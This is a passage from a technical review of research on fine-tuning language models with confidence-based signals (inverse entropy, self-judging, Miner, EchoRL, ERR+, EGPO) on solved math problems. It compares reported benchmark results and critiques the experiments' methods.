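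How much this matters depends on which questions Hiss and colleagues used to choose the winning setting. They chose each run's stopping point by pass@1 on a separate validation set, which guards against part of the problem. But the winning row of the DPO sweep, 13.56% and 53.00%, is identical to the DPO result in the main comparison, and both come from 200 questions with eight samples each. They may have chosen the setting on validation questions and then reported its test results, or chosen it on the test itself.

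The published figures don't show how much results vary between training runs. One evaluation of 200 questions can only give a pass@8 that is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, so a figure such as 61.75% is probably an average over repeated runs, but the results don't include the number of runs or the spread between them. The standard errors above cover only the choice of test questions and completions. A second training run with a different random seed could change the results by more than those errors.

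## Why the signals fail on word problems and on instruction-tuned models

Hiss and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K and added the random-ranking control that was missing from the experiment on solved chain sums. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its completions for the 2,302 solved questions and tested it on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. SFT raised the base model's scores only slightly, from 67.83% to 68.10% on pass@1 and from 93.25% to 93.70% on pass@8.

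| Ranked by | DPO, pass@1 | DPO, pass@8 | σ-RRHF, pass@1 | σ-RRHF, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | 75.52 | 94.92 | 70.29 | 93.48 |
| Inverse entropy | 71.17 | 94.01 | 70.50 | 93.80 |
| Self-judge | 69.34 | 93.71 | 55.43 | 92.57 |
| Random scores | 67.74 | 93.56 | 64.57 | 94.09 |

These figures are more precise than the chain-sum ones because the test is bigger. The difference between two pass@1 scores has a standard error of at most about 1.8 points, again ignoring variation between training runs. The strong judge's 7.7-point gain under DPO is well above that, and the 3.3-point gain from inverse entropy is probably real too. The self-judge's 1.5-point gain could be chance. Pass@8 hardly changed in any run, so training changed how reliably the model solves problems it can already solve sometimes.

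### Splitting the self-judge's loss

The worst result is σ-RRHF with the self-judge, which ended 12.4 points below the untrained model even though every completion in the training set was correct. Random scores give a way to divide up that loss. They contain no information about quality, and σ-RRHF still lost 3.3 points with them. That is roughly what the loss function costs by itself. The other 9.1 points, nearly three quarters of the total, come from the self-judge's ranking being worse than no ranking at all. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up, which they may not.)

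SFT on the same pool did not lower the score, so training on correct completions is not harmful in itself. σ-RRHF's 3.3-point loss must come from something it does differently, such as copying a single completion per question or pushing the probabilities towards an arbitrary order without a reference model to limit the change. DPO has a reference model, and training with random pairs changed its score by 0.1 points, which fits the suspicion that arbitrary preferences mostly cancel out.

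Subtracting the random row shows what each ranking contributed:

| Ranked by | DPO, compared with random | σ-RRHF, compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | +7.8 | +5.7 |
| Inverse entropy | +3.4 | +5.9 |
| Self-judge | +1.6 | −9.1 |

Inverse entropy contributed more under σ-RRHF than under DPO. Its final score was still slightly lower there, because σ-RRHF started from a worse position.

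The self-judge row is harder to explain. The self-judge's rankings did no harm under DPO but a great deal of harm under σ-RRHF. Hiss and colleagues suggest that σ-RRHF amplifies a biased ranking because it fits the order of all eight completions, while DPO uses only the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. The imitation term in σ-RRHF seems at least as important. It probably dominates training, so the model mostly learns to copy the completion the self-judge ranked highest. DPO has no such term, and in its self-judge run the gap between chosen and rejected completions stayed near zero throughout training. The model hardly learned the self-judge's preferences, so those preferences could do little harm.

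### How far the rankings agree

To find out why the self-judge failed, Hiss and colleagues compared its rankings with those of Qwen3-30B, the strong judge. They used Spearman's rank correlation, computed separately for each question and then averaged. For $n$ completions without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of completion $i$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

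Here is a made-up group of four:

| Completion | Strong judge | Inverse entropy | Self-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Inverse entropy swaps A and B, so the squared differences sum to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. For the self-judge they sum to 12, and $\rho = 1 - 72/60 = -0.2$. The self-judge ranks A, B and C in the same order as the strong judge but moves D from last place to first, so σ-RRHF would imitate D. A judge that moved A to last place and left the others in order would also get −0.2, but σ-RRHF would then imitate B, which is a good choice. An average correlation can't distinguish these two cases, although they would have very different effects on training.

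The measured agreement was as follows, with the chain-sum figures coming from the easier training set:

| Rankings compared | Chain sums, mean (median) | Questions above 0 | GSM8K, mean (median) | Questions above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge and self-judge | +0.15 (+0.19) | 62.0% | −0.20 (−0.24) | 27.9% |
| Strong judge and inverse entropy | +0.44 (+0.50) | 89.4% | +0.56 (+0.63) | 94.0% |
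| Self-judge and inverse entropy | +0.16 (+0.19) | 68.5% | −0.20 (−0.22) | 30.9% |

In their main discussion, Hiss and colleagues quote a median of 0.19 for the self-judge on chain sums alongside a mean of −0.2 for GSM8K.

A correlation of −0.20 is weak, corresponding to the two judges agreeing on roughly 43% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. But it is too far from zero to come from random ranking, which would almost certainly have put the average over 2,302 questions within 0.02 of zero. Position bias can't explain it either, since it only pulls agreement towards chance. The self-judge must be responding to something in the text that the strong judge dislikes.

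### What the self-judge may be responding to

The judging instructions may be one cause of the failure. The base model, which judges its own solutions, needs worked comparisons in its prompt, whereas the stronger judge, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, receives only a list of criteria. The two judges therefore differ in their instructions as well as in ability. Qwen3-30B's criteria include whether a solution documents all its sub-steps, but in two of the base model's three worked comparisons, a solution loses marks for restating or checking values.

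If the self-judge learned to prefer terse solutions, that would explain several results. Its ranking would conflict with inverse entropy, because routine explanatory text tends to lower the mean entropy. A model that imitated the solutions the judge preferred would write out less of its working and make more mistakes on the first attempt, but would still solve most problems at least once in eight tries. This matches the results, where pass@1 fell by 12.4 points and pass@8 by only 0.7.

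A preference for short solutions would do less harm on chain sums than on word problems. A chain-sum solution can leave out the opening plan but still has to compute every partial result, while a short solution to a word problem may skip the sentence that works out which quantity to divide by which.

This is a guess. The published results don't include the lengths of the completions each judge preferred, but anyone with the stored rankings could check the guess in an afternoon.

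### Whether the strong judge is a valid standard

Nobody checked Qwen3-30B's rankings against human judgments or a measure of robustness, although the analysis above treats disagreement with them as a fault. On the easier chain-sum set, σ-RRHF scored slightly higher with inverse entropy than with Qwen3-30B's rankings. With the self-judge's rankings, it scored within a point of the Qwen3-30B result, even though the two judges agreed only weakly. Agreement with Qwen3-30B is evidently a poor guide to how useful a ranking will be on chain sums.

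Agreement is a better guide on GSM8K. Under σ-RRHF, the two rankings with positive agreement beat random scores, and the one with negative agreement did far worse than random. Under DPO, the strong judge beat inverse entropy by 4.4 points, a gap unlikely to come from the choice of test questions. But under σ-RRHF the two scored about the same (70.29% and 70.50%). One possible reason is that σ-RRHF depends mainly on the top completion, while DPO depends equally on the top and bottom ones. Inverse entropy may be about as good as the strong judge at identifying a completion worth copying, but worse at identifying one worth avoiding.

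The best evidence for the strong judge is therefore that training on its choices worked. That makes it useful for training on GSM8K, but not necessarily a standard for what a good solution is. The judge is also a separate, larger model, and a trainer who can run Qwen3-30B could have it write solutions instead of ranking a small model's. The 75.52% is therefore better read as a target for the small model's own signals than as evidence that those signals work.

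### The instruction-tuned model

Hiss and colleagues then applied DPO to Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction-tuned version of the same model. For comparison, they also trained it on ordinary pairs from hard questions, each with a correct and an incorrect completion ranked by the strong judge.

| Training of the tuned model | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.32 | 93.71 |
| Solved questions, self-judge | 84.14 | 93.78 |
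| Solved questions, inverse entropy | 82.13 | 92.57 |
| Solved questions, strong judge | 84.44 | 93.93 |
| Hard questions, correct against incorrect | 84.95 | 94.16 |

Only the 2.2-point fall with inverse entropy stands out from the noise, and not by much, since the difference has a standard error of up to 1.4 points. Hiss and colleagues' explanation is that instruction tuning has already lowered the model's entropy, so lowering it further over-optimizes a proxy for quality.

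That may explain the fall, but it can't explain the other results in the table. The judges' rankings don't use entropy, and they didn't help either. Pairs of correct and incorrect answers, the conventional training signal, also didn't help. So the tuned model's failure to improve isn't limited to solved questions.

The signals fail on the tuned model partly because it has less room to improve. If training improves only reliability, the possible gain is roughly limited by the gap between pass@8 and pass@1, which is 25.4 points for the base model and 9.4 for the tuned one. DPO with the strong judge closed 30% of the base model's gap. Closing the same share of the tuned model's gap would have added 2.8 points, but the actual gain was 0.1. Inverse entropy closed 13% of the base model's gap. The same share of the tuned model's gap would be 1.2 points, too little for this test to detect reliably.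 The smaller gap explains why any gains would be hard to see, but it doesn't explain why inverse entropy made the tuned model worse.

### Confidence rewards on other tuned models

Other experiments reward a model for its confidence directly, without first filtering for correct answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained models this way on 7,500 MATH problems and tested them on GSM8K, among other sets. The contrast after 20 steps is stark:

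| Model | Before | Rewarding self-certainty | Rewarding low token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 86.0 | 82.1 | 81.6 |

Both models got worse with longer training. To test whether the starting entropy was responsible, Zhang and colleagues built intermediate models by averaging the weights of a base model and its tuned version. The base model (entropy 0.812) improved substantially, as did a mixture with 15% tuned weights (0.489). Training brought little or no improvement to a mixture with 20% tuned weights (0.436) or to the fully tuned model (0.377).

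Mixing in tuned weights changes the model's entropy, but it also brings in the tuned model's tendency to put the answer where the grading program looks for it. This matters because most of the base model's gain came from better formatting. On MATH500, 20 steps of training cut Qwen2.5-3B's badly formatted responses from 67 to 3. The number of correct, properly formatted answers rose from 260 to 288, but the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. A tuned model has already learned the format, so it would gain less from this training whatever its entropy.

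Formatting is a less likely explanation for the GSM8K gains in the experiment on solved questions. Every completion in that experiment had passed the answer checker, so SFT would have taught the format just as well, but it gained only 0.3 points.

*No Free Lunch* lists Qwen3-1.7B as a base model, but it probably tested the tuned version. The model's starting score of 83.6% on GSM8K is close to the 84.3% that Hiss and colleagues measured for the tuned version and far from their 67.8% for the base version, which Alibaba distributes under a separate name. If so, the results count against the claim that confidence rewards don't help tuned models, because rewarding low token entropy raised the model's score to 86.7% on GSM8K after 20 steps, and from 58.7% to 72.0% on MATH500.

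That gain probably comes from the limit on response length. Qwen3-1.7B reasons at length before answering, and the test cut it off after 3,072 tokens. In two of the published examples, the untrained model reached the right answer and then kept rechecking it until it hit the limit. Training it to be more confident shortened the checking, so it finished more answers in time, which is useful under a fixed limit but isn't an improvement in reasoning.

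*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples. With a token-entropy reward, the model peaked at 16.6% on a programming benchmark after 30 steps, ahead of the 15.4% it reached after 100 steps of GRPO with real test results. Its responses averaged about 7,300 tokens early in training, close to the limit of 8,192. When the limit was raised to 16,000 tokens for an evaluation at step 80, the model trained with GRPO scored 17.9%, compared with 14.0% for the one trained with the entropy reward.

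This model was also far from confident at the start. Its mean surprisal was about 1.05, higher than the base model's entropy in the mixing experiment, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison. Instruction-tuned models can therefore start with quite different levels of uncertainty. A model tuned to give short, direct answers may have little left to remove, while one tuned to reason at length may have plenty. The survey by Yang and colleagues likewise describes entropy minimization as sensitive to the model's initial entropy, whatever training produced it.

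Prabhudesai and colleagues make the strongest claim that confidence rewards help instruction-tuned models. They trained six such models to lower their token entropy and compared the results with a reward for format alone. On GSM8K the gains were tiny for every model except Mistral. They were larger on MATH500 and on problems from the AMC and AIME competitions. However, only for GSM8K did the models train on questions separate from the test. For the other benchmarks they trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. That is a legitimate way to adapt a model to a known set of problems, but it doesn't show that the improvement carries over to new ones. The GSM8K results are therefore the most comparable with the experiment on solved questions, and they are also the weakest.

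Results on the harder benchmarks also call for some caution, because Wu, Zhang and colleagues observe that gains from spurious rewards appear mostly in Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME. Mistral's gain on GSM8K may therefore be stronger evidence for the method than a larger Qwen gain on MATH-500.

Baselines are another concern. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* examined seven papers, three of them on confidence rewards, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than other evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model's score in those other evaluations. However, the critique compares numbers from different test set-ups, and its writers agreed in the discussion that rerunning every model in one set-up would be better. As far as they knew, the trained models weren't public. The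 critique therefore gives a reason to doubt the size of the gains, but it doesn't show that there were none.

### Weighing the explanations

The self-judge probably collapsed under σ-RRHF because it systematically favored the wrong kind of solution, a bias that may come from the prompt. Random scores did much better with the same loss, so the problem seems to lie in the judge's scores. Lack of ability alone wouldn't explain the gap, since a judge with no ability would have matched the random scores.

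The form of the task must matter too. The clearest sign is that imitating correct completions, with no quality signal, added 8.8 points on chain sums but 0.3 on GSM8K. The model learns something from repeating solved chain sums, presumably more reliable arithmetic, that it hardly learns from solved word problems. No ranking could be expected to recover the whole difference, but the strong judge's result under DPO shows that a good ranking can get something useful out of solved word problems.

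The choice of loss function matters less than the headline scores suggest, and its effect depends on the ranking used with it. σ-RRHF won on chain sums and DPO won on GSM8K, which Hiss and colleagues tentatively connect with the difference between a constrained task and free-form reasoning. But with inverse entropy, the two losses differ by only 0.7 points on GSM8K. The large differences appear with the self-judge and the strong judge.

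Low starting entropy plausibly explains why inverse entropy harms instruction-tuned models, and the *No Free Lunch* results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct support this explanation. But its effect has not been separated from those of formatting, response length and how much room the model has to improve.

### Experiments that would separate them

The easiest test is to reverse the self-judge's GSM8K ranking and run σ-RRHF again. If the ranking is informative but inverted, the reversed version should beat the 64.57% from random scores. If the reversed version also does badly, σ-RRHF is probably fragile with any strongly patterned ranking, in either direction. If the terseness explanation is right, ranking the completions by length alone, shortest first, should reproduce much of the fall to 55.43%. Giving both judges the same prompt would show how much of their disagreement comes from the instructions.

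One could isolate the effect of the task's form by rewriting chain sums as short stories. "A depot holds 381 crates, receives 706 and ships 602" needs the same operations as a bare sum, but the model has to find them in the text. Training on both versions with the same numbers, losses and rankings would hold the arithmetic fixed. If inverse entropy kept its advantage over SFT on the stories, the difficulty with GSM8K would come from working out what to calculate, not from the wording itself.

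A fairer test would give the tuned model as much room to improve as the base model had. A trainer could take the base model, the tuned model and a few mixtures of the two, and choose test questions for each so that its pass@8 exceeds its pass@1 by about 25 points. Each model would train on its own solved questions with random, inverse-entropy and strong-judge rankings, over several random seeds and with a generous length limit. If inverse entropy still hurt only the low-entropy models while the strong judge helped all of them, lowered entropy would be the right explanation. If both rankings helped every model, the tuned model's poor results on GSM8K would mostly reflect how little room it had to improve there.

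## Rewarding the hesitant correct answer instead of the confident one

Inverse entropy picks out the correct answer that the model wrote most confidently. But a model that already writes an answer confidently has little left to learn from it, so some researchers instead reinforce the correct answers the model wrote least confidently.

Jiang and colleagues designed Miner, their method for training on solved questions, to reward hesitant correct answers instead of confident ones. They argue that a model has not mastered all its correct answers to a question equally well. If an answer depended on a few low-probability tokens, the model could easily have written something else there and gone wrong. Making those tokens more probable should make the correct answer easier to repeat.

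### How Miner works

Miner runs inside GRPO. The trainer samples 16 completions per question, and groups with both right and wrong completions get their usual advantages. For a solved group, where GRPO would give only zeros, the trainer does the following:

1. Score each completion by its mean surprisal (its average negative log-probability per token), so that a less certain completion scores higher.
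2. Subtract the group's average score.
3. Replace negative values with zero.
4. Multiply the result, for each token, by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token.
5. Scale everything down if the solved groups' total exceeds a set fraction of the mixed groups' total.

Here is a made-up group of four:

| Completion | Mean surprisal | Minus the average (0.30) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
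| A | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.30 |

Training neither reinforces nor penalizes the confident answers, A and B. Within D, a token with probability 0.99 gets an advantage of $0.30 \times 0.01^2 = 0.00003$, one with probability 0.5 gets 0.075, and one with probability 0.1 gets 0.243. Nearly all the reinforcement therefore goes to the few tokens the model assigned low probability.

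For the last step, let $\tau_{\text{mixed}}$ and $\tau_{\text{solved}}$ be the sums of the absolute advantages over all tokens in the batch's mixed and solved groups. The scaling factor is

$$\kappa = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{\lambda_{\max}\,\tau_{\text{mixed}}}{\tau_{\text{solved}}}\Big)$$

with $\lambda_{\max} = 0.0015$. If the mixed groups add up to 100,000 and the solved ones to 300, the limit is 150 and every advantage in the solved groups is halved. D's least likely token then gets 0.12, about a fifth of what a correct completion earns in GRPO when six of eight are right.

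Unlike GRPO, Miner doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. That division would give a group whose surprisals differ by 0.001 as strong a signal as one whose surprisals differ by 0.5. Without it, a trivial question such as 1 + 1 contributes almost nothing, because every answer has low surprisal.

A limit of 0.15% sounds too small to matter, but it understates the effect. In a mixed group, positive and negative advantages partly cancel, while Miner's are all positive. They also fall on improbable tokens, where the same advantage changes the model most. (The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is $1-p$.)

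### What Miner gained

Jiang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on a set of mathematics problems and averaged the results over six benchmarks. They also tried OctoThinker-8B, a Llama-based model with extra mathematical pretraining, and trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions. Pass@K in this table uses 128 samples per question on the four small competition sets, 16 on the two larger mathematics sets and 4 on the medical sets.

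| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, Miner | pass@K, GRPO | pass@K, Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.97 | 45.55 | 70.69 | 74.92 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.70 | 47.07 | 70.39 | 77.03 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 44.83 | 48.94 | 73.32 | 78.50 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 32.55 | 34.73 | 64.38 | 66.13 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, medical | 58.57 | 59.96 | 69.86 | 71.70 |

Miner scored higher on both measures every time. Dynamic sampling, which discards solved groups and samples others, reached a pass@1 of 40.74 on the 4B model and 44.59 on the 8B model, no better than plain GRPO.

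The averages give a set of 30 problems as much weight as one of 581. For the 4B model, a net gain of six problems out of 90 on three competition sets accounts for 3.3 of the 4.2 points gained in pass@K. The two larger sets are more reliable, and pass@1 still rises on both, from 83.71 to 86.93 on MATH500 and from 52.19 to 57.07 on OlympiadBench. The improvement over GRPO was zero on the three easiest levels of MATH500 and 5.2 points on harder problems, which fits the idea that Miner has little effect on material the model has already mastered.

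The timing of Miner's gain is a concern, because its score on the development set, AIME 2024, rose by more than five points in the last 30 of 314 training steps. Jiang and colleagues continued the Miner runs for another pass through the data, and the score kept rising, but the published curves show no GRPO run of the same length, so GRPO might have caught up. The GRPO baseline also looks weak at the largest size, since going from 8B to 14B parameters added only 0.13 points.

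The medical run had the most solved questions but gained the least in pass@1. OctoThinker had far fewer solved questions than the Qwen models and gained 2.2 points. If the extra signal from solved questions drives the improvement, runs with more of them should probably gain more, but the tasks and models differ too much for this to be strong evidence against Miner.

### Is it the hesitation that helps?

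Jiang and colleagues removed parts of Miner one at a time on the 4B model.

| Variant | pass@1 | pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.97 | 70.69 |
| Miner | 45.55 | 74.92 |
| Same bonus for every correct answer | 35.66 | 59.49 |
| No token weights | 44.32 | 72.83 |
| No cap | 40.33 | 70.08 |

The runs with the fixed bonus and without the cap both crashed, so their scores come from the last checkpoint before the crash.

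The fixed-bonus run gave every completion of a solved question an advantage of 0.05. Its failure is good evidence that simply reinforcing correct answers doesn't work in this setting, though Jiang and colleagues take it as proof that the gains come from rewarding uncertainty. Simple reinforcement may fail because a model samples each answer in proportion to its probability, so the effects of rewarding every sample equally cancel out on average. With 16 samples the cancellation is imperfect, and answers that happen to appear become more probable while the others become less so. Over hundreds of steps, the model could settle on a few ways of answering, which fits the 11-point fall in pass@K.

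But the fixed bonus may have failed because of its size. If solved and mixed groups contain similar numbers of tokens, Miner's cap limits the average advantage in solved groups to about 0.0015, and the fixed bonus of 0.05 is more than thirty times that. The description of the fixed-bonus run doesn't mention the cap, and removing the cap was enough to crash Miner itself. The published ablations don't include a fairer control that keeps the cap and reverses the ranking, reinforcing completions with below-average surprisal.

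The cap is delicate too:

| $\lambda_{\max}$ | pass@1 | pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 40.97 | 70.69 |
| 0.0010 | 42.43 | 69.41 |
| 0.0015 | 45.55 | 74.92 |
| 0.0020 | 41.20 | 73.19 |

Raising the limit by a third wiped out almost the whole gain in pass@1. Jiang and colleagues still describe the method as insensitive to this setting, because the value they found on the 4B model also worked on larger Qwen3 models and on Llama. That reasonably answers the concern that they tuned the setting to one set of test scores, but it doesn't explain the sharp peak. The late surge might explain it if only the run at 0.0015 had surged by step 314. In that case the table mostly shows how fast each run improved, and longer runs would show smaller differences between settings.

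The choice of which questions to reward uncertainty on may matter as much as the way it is rewarded. Four other methods encourage exploration on groups that mix correct and wrong answers, for instance by adding a bonus for high-entropy tokens. In the same experiments they averaged between 37.40 and 39.72, all below plain GRPO. Jiang and colleagues ran each method with its published settings, which may not suit this model. Still, rewarding uncertainty can compete with rewarding correctness in a mixed group, which can't happen on a solved question because every answer is correct.

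### Imitating an answer up to its hardest step

*EchoRL* (2026) uses a different kind of update. In its motivating example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave four correct solutions to a question about a quartic polynomial. Three multiplied everything out, and one used the derivative of a logarithm as a shortcut. The shortcut solution had much higher entropy than the others, but GRPO gave all four an advantage of zero.

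The method splits every correct completion into steps at line breaks and averages the token entropy within each step. It finds the most uncertain step among all the correct completions for the question, then trains the model to imitate that completion from its beginning through the end of that step. The imitation loss is added to the ordinary GRPO objective with a weight of 0.001.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, EchoRL raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.0, and over three tests outside mathematics from 55.6 to 58.4. Three repeated runs gave similar mathematics averages, 44.6 for GRPO and 46.8 with EchoRL, with margins of 0.4 or less. Using the method only for the first 200 steps gave 44.6, almost no gain, while using it only for steps 300 to 500 gave 46.8. Solved questions become more common later in training, so this pattern is consistent with the benefit coming from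 them. However, the method also acts on mixed groups that contain a correct answer, and the results don't show how much of the gain comes from each.

The gains extend to instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 34.4 to 33.1 under GRPO alone but rose to 36.5 with EchoRL. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 18.1 under GRPO and 21.4 with EchoRL. Inverse entropy, however, lowered the score of the tuned Qwen3-1.7B.

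### Rewarding the moment when uncertainty falls

*ERR+* looks at changes in entropy instead of its level. In its first training phase, a correct completion earns a bonus for every drop in entropy from one token to the next:

$$\text{bonus} = 0.3 \times \frac{\sum_t \max(H_{t-1}-H_t-0.01,\ 0)}{\ln(T+1)}$$

where $T$ is the length of the reasoning. If the entropy goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and back to 0.2, the drop counts for 0.69. Entropy has to rise before it can fall, so over a long completion the drops and rises add up to nearly the same total. A completion with no hesitation at all earns nothing. The bonus therefore favours answers in which the model hesitated and then committed itself. A second phase rewards correct answers that are shorter than the others in their group.

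After training on GSM8K with this method, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 68.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 64.2% with GRPO. The 68.4% is from the best of four runs, whose mean was 66.1%. The first phase alone reached 66.8%.

The bonus probably doesn't rank correct answers at all, because the reward ceiling limits it to at most 0.5. After the first phase, the average GSM8K completion was 1,612 tokens long, and the rewarded drops in a completion added up to about 281 on average. The formula gives a bonus of about 11 for those values. Nearly every correct completion would then hit the ceiling, and a solved group would again have eight equal rewards. The training code may scale entropy differently from the formula, but if it doesn't, the gain must come from something else.

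*ERR+* also reports results for PEAR, a method that penalizes entropy during reasoning to shorten it. PEAR averaged 78.2 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 81.8 for GRPO, and 77.2 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 81.7. These gaps are weak evidence against favouring confidence, because six of the 30 AIME problems account for the entire gap on the 4B model, and PEAR stayed within a point of GRPO on the two DeepSeek models. PEAR also shortened the answers, which may have hurt more on hard problems than the loss of hesitation did.

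### A method that favours confident answers

Zhao, Yang and colleagues take the other side. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Know*, treat a confident correct answer as knowledge worth consolidating. Their method, EGPO, gives each completion a weight equal to the group's average surprisal divided by its own, limited to between 0.8 and 2. Correct answers never get a weight below 1, and wrong answers never get one above 1. With an average of 0.30, the weights are as follows:

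| Surprisal | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.8 |

The trainer multiplies the GRPO advantage by this weight, which doubles the advantage for confident correct answers and slightly reduces the penalty for hesitant wrong ones. EGPO skips questions where every completion is right, and gives each completion an advantage of −1 before weighting when all of them are wrong.

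On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, EGPO raised MATH-500 from 80.80 under GRPO to 84.60 and GSM8K from 83.40 to 89.84. Some of the gain may come from groups in which every answer is wrong, which GRPO can't use. A more informative result comes from an ablation on the 1.5B model, in which Zhao and colleagues let the weights of hesitant correct answers fall below 1. The average over three benchmarks was 59.7, compared with 63.7 and 65.0 in the two sets of scores they published for the full method. So lowering the weights of hesitant correct answers reduced scores even in a method designed to favour confident answers.

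These methods use different models and benchmarks, so the sizes of their gains aren't comparable, but their choices are:

| Method | Questions used | What it reinforces most among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | Solved only | Improbable tokens in the least certain answers |
| EchoRL | Any with a correct answer | The opening of one answer, up to its most uncertain step |
| ERR+, first phase | Any with a correct answer | Answers with large falls in entropy |
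| EGPO | Mixed and all-wrong | The most certain answers |

### Do the two directions contradict each other?

On most completions, the surprisal used by Miner and the entropy used by inverse entropy identify the same answer as the confident one, so the two methods reward opposite answers. They are not exact opposites, because the two measures can differ when the model samples an unlikely token.

Which choice is better depends on why the model hesitated:

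| Source of the hesitation | Copying a confident answer instead | Reinforcing the hesitant answer |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless choice of words | Loses little | Wastes the update |
| A correct digit it nearly got wrong | Leaves that digit unreliable | Makes the digit more reliable |
| A layout that makes the arithmetic harder | Avoids a bad habit | Strengthens it |
| A slip that didn't affect the answer | Avoids copying the slip | Makes the slip more likely |
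| A better method that it rarely uses | Loses the method | Practises it |

The slip is the most worrying case for Miner. In the made-up chain sum with two errors that cancel, the wrong digits would normally be improbable, so that completion could easily have the highest surprisal in its group. The token weights would then direct much of the reinforcement to the two wrong digits. Such accidents should be rare on questions the model solves 16 times out of 16, but small errors that the model later corrects are more common.

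Jiang and colleagues show one example of which tokens are reinforced. They highlight "Checking", "Combining", "Let" and "So", among others, and interpret them as reasoning actions. "Checking" is a good candidate, but "So" may be only a harmless choice of wording.

*EchoRL* comes closest to testing the two directions against each other. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trainer imitated whole correct completions, chosen either for high entropy or for having the lowest average step entropy in the group. These are the mathematics averages:

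| Added imitation target | With GRPO | With DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 47.9 |
| Lowest-entropy completion | 42.9 | 46.1 |
| High-entropy completion | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| Excerpt up to the most uncertain step | 47.0 | 49.9 |

Judging by the spread between repeated runs, imitating the most confident answer probably does hurt, but the 0.7-point gain from imitating a hesitant one could be chance. The comparison includes mixed groups as well as solved ones, so it doesn't show what is best for solved questions alone. It conflicts with Hiss and colleagues' GSM8K results, where preferring low-entropy completions beat a random ranking.

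Model size doesn't explain the conflict. Hiss and colleagues used a 1.7B model, but EchoRL beat GRPO by 2.0 points on a 1.5B model, and Miner's gains show no trend between 4B and 14B. EGPO improved both 1.5B and 7B models by favouring confidence.

The difference between whole answers and single tokens explains a little more. Even when a model imitates a confident completion, it learns mostly from that completion's least certain tokens. In that sense, both approaches train on uncertainty, but they choose different completions. EchoRL also gained more from training on the excerpt than on the whole completion. But Miner without token weights beat GRPO by 3.4 points, so concentrating on a few tokens can't be why rewarding hesitant correct answers works.

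A stronger candidate explanation is how the training data is collected. Hiss and colleagues trained on stored completions, while Miner and EchoRL sample new ones throughout training. With a fixed set, a model can become less varied without hurting its training. With repeated sampling, a less varied model finds fewer alternative solutions and produces fewer mixed groups to learn from. Consistent with this, step-level entropy fell quickly under GRPO and stayed much higher with EchoRL. EGPO is the main objection, because it favours confident answers during repeated sampling and still improves. However, it never turns down hesitant correct answers and it leaves out solved questions, which may be enough to preserve variety.

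The results don't show a clean split between inverse entropy consolidating what the model knows and Miner making it explore. Inverse entropy raised both pass@1 and pass@8 on chain sums, and Miner also raised both measures. On the hardest competition sets, the model trained with Miner still outperformed the untrained one at 512 samples per question.

Miner's training curves suggest that the model explores first and consolidates later. On the 4B model, entropy rose for most of the run, then dropped quickly as the scores surged. Reinforcing improbable tokens could produce that pattern by itself. If the model is choosing between two tokens and the reinforced one starts at a probability of 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. It rises to 0.69 when the probability reaches 0.5 and falls back to 0.33 at 0.9. A method that rewards hesitation can therefore make the model more confident in answers it used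 to reach by luck.

The two directions may therefore suit different stages of training. A base model writes a lot of untidy text, and training it to copy its most confident answers quickly cleans that up. After several hundred steps of reinforcement learning, or after instruction tuning, the text is already tidy and the remaining weaknesses are in the parts of an answer where the model is uncertain. This would explain why EchoRL did not improve GRPO in the first 200 training steps and why it helped tuned models that had little to gain from more confidence. It is less clear whether this explains the results for EGPO, which also improved two DeepSeek models that had already been extensively fine-tuned.

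A direct test would start from two checkpoints of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from late in it. The trainer would collect solved questions at each checkpoint and train the model to imitate either the most confident completion, the least confident one or a random one, with the same loss and total weight. Running each version once on stored completions and once on freshly sampled ones would separate the effect of the training stage from the effect of how the data is collected.

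## What a model can learn from its own confidence

Inverse entropy and Miner's surprisal score both use probabilities that the model already assigns, so neither adds any information about mathematics. Training on them could still enable the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it could only sharpen the model, making it more likely to produce what it already preferred. Experiments that reward only confidence can help distinguish these outcomes, because no answer key supplies outside information.

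### Confidence as the only reward

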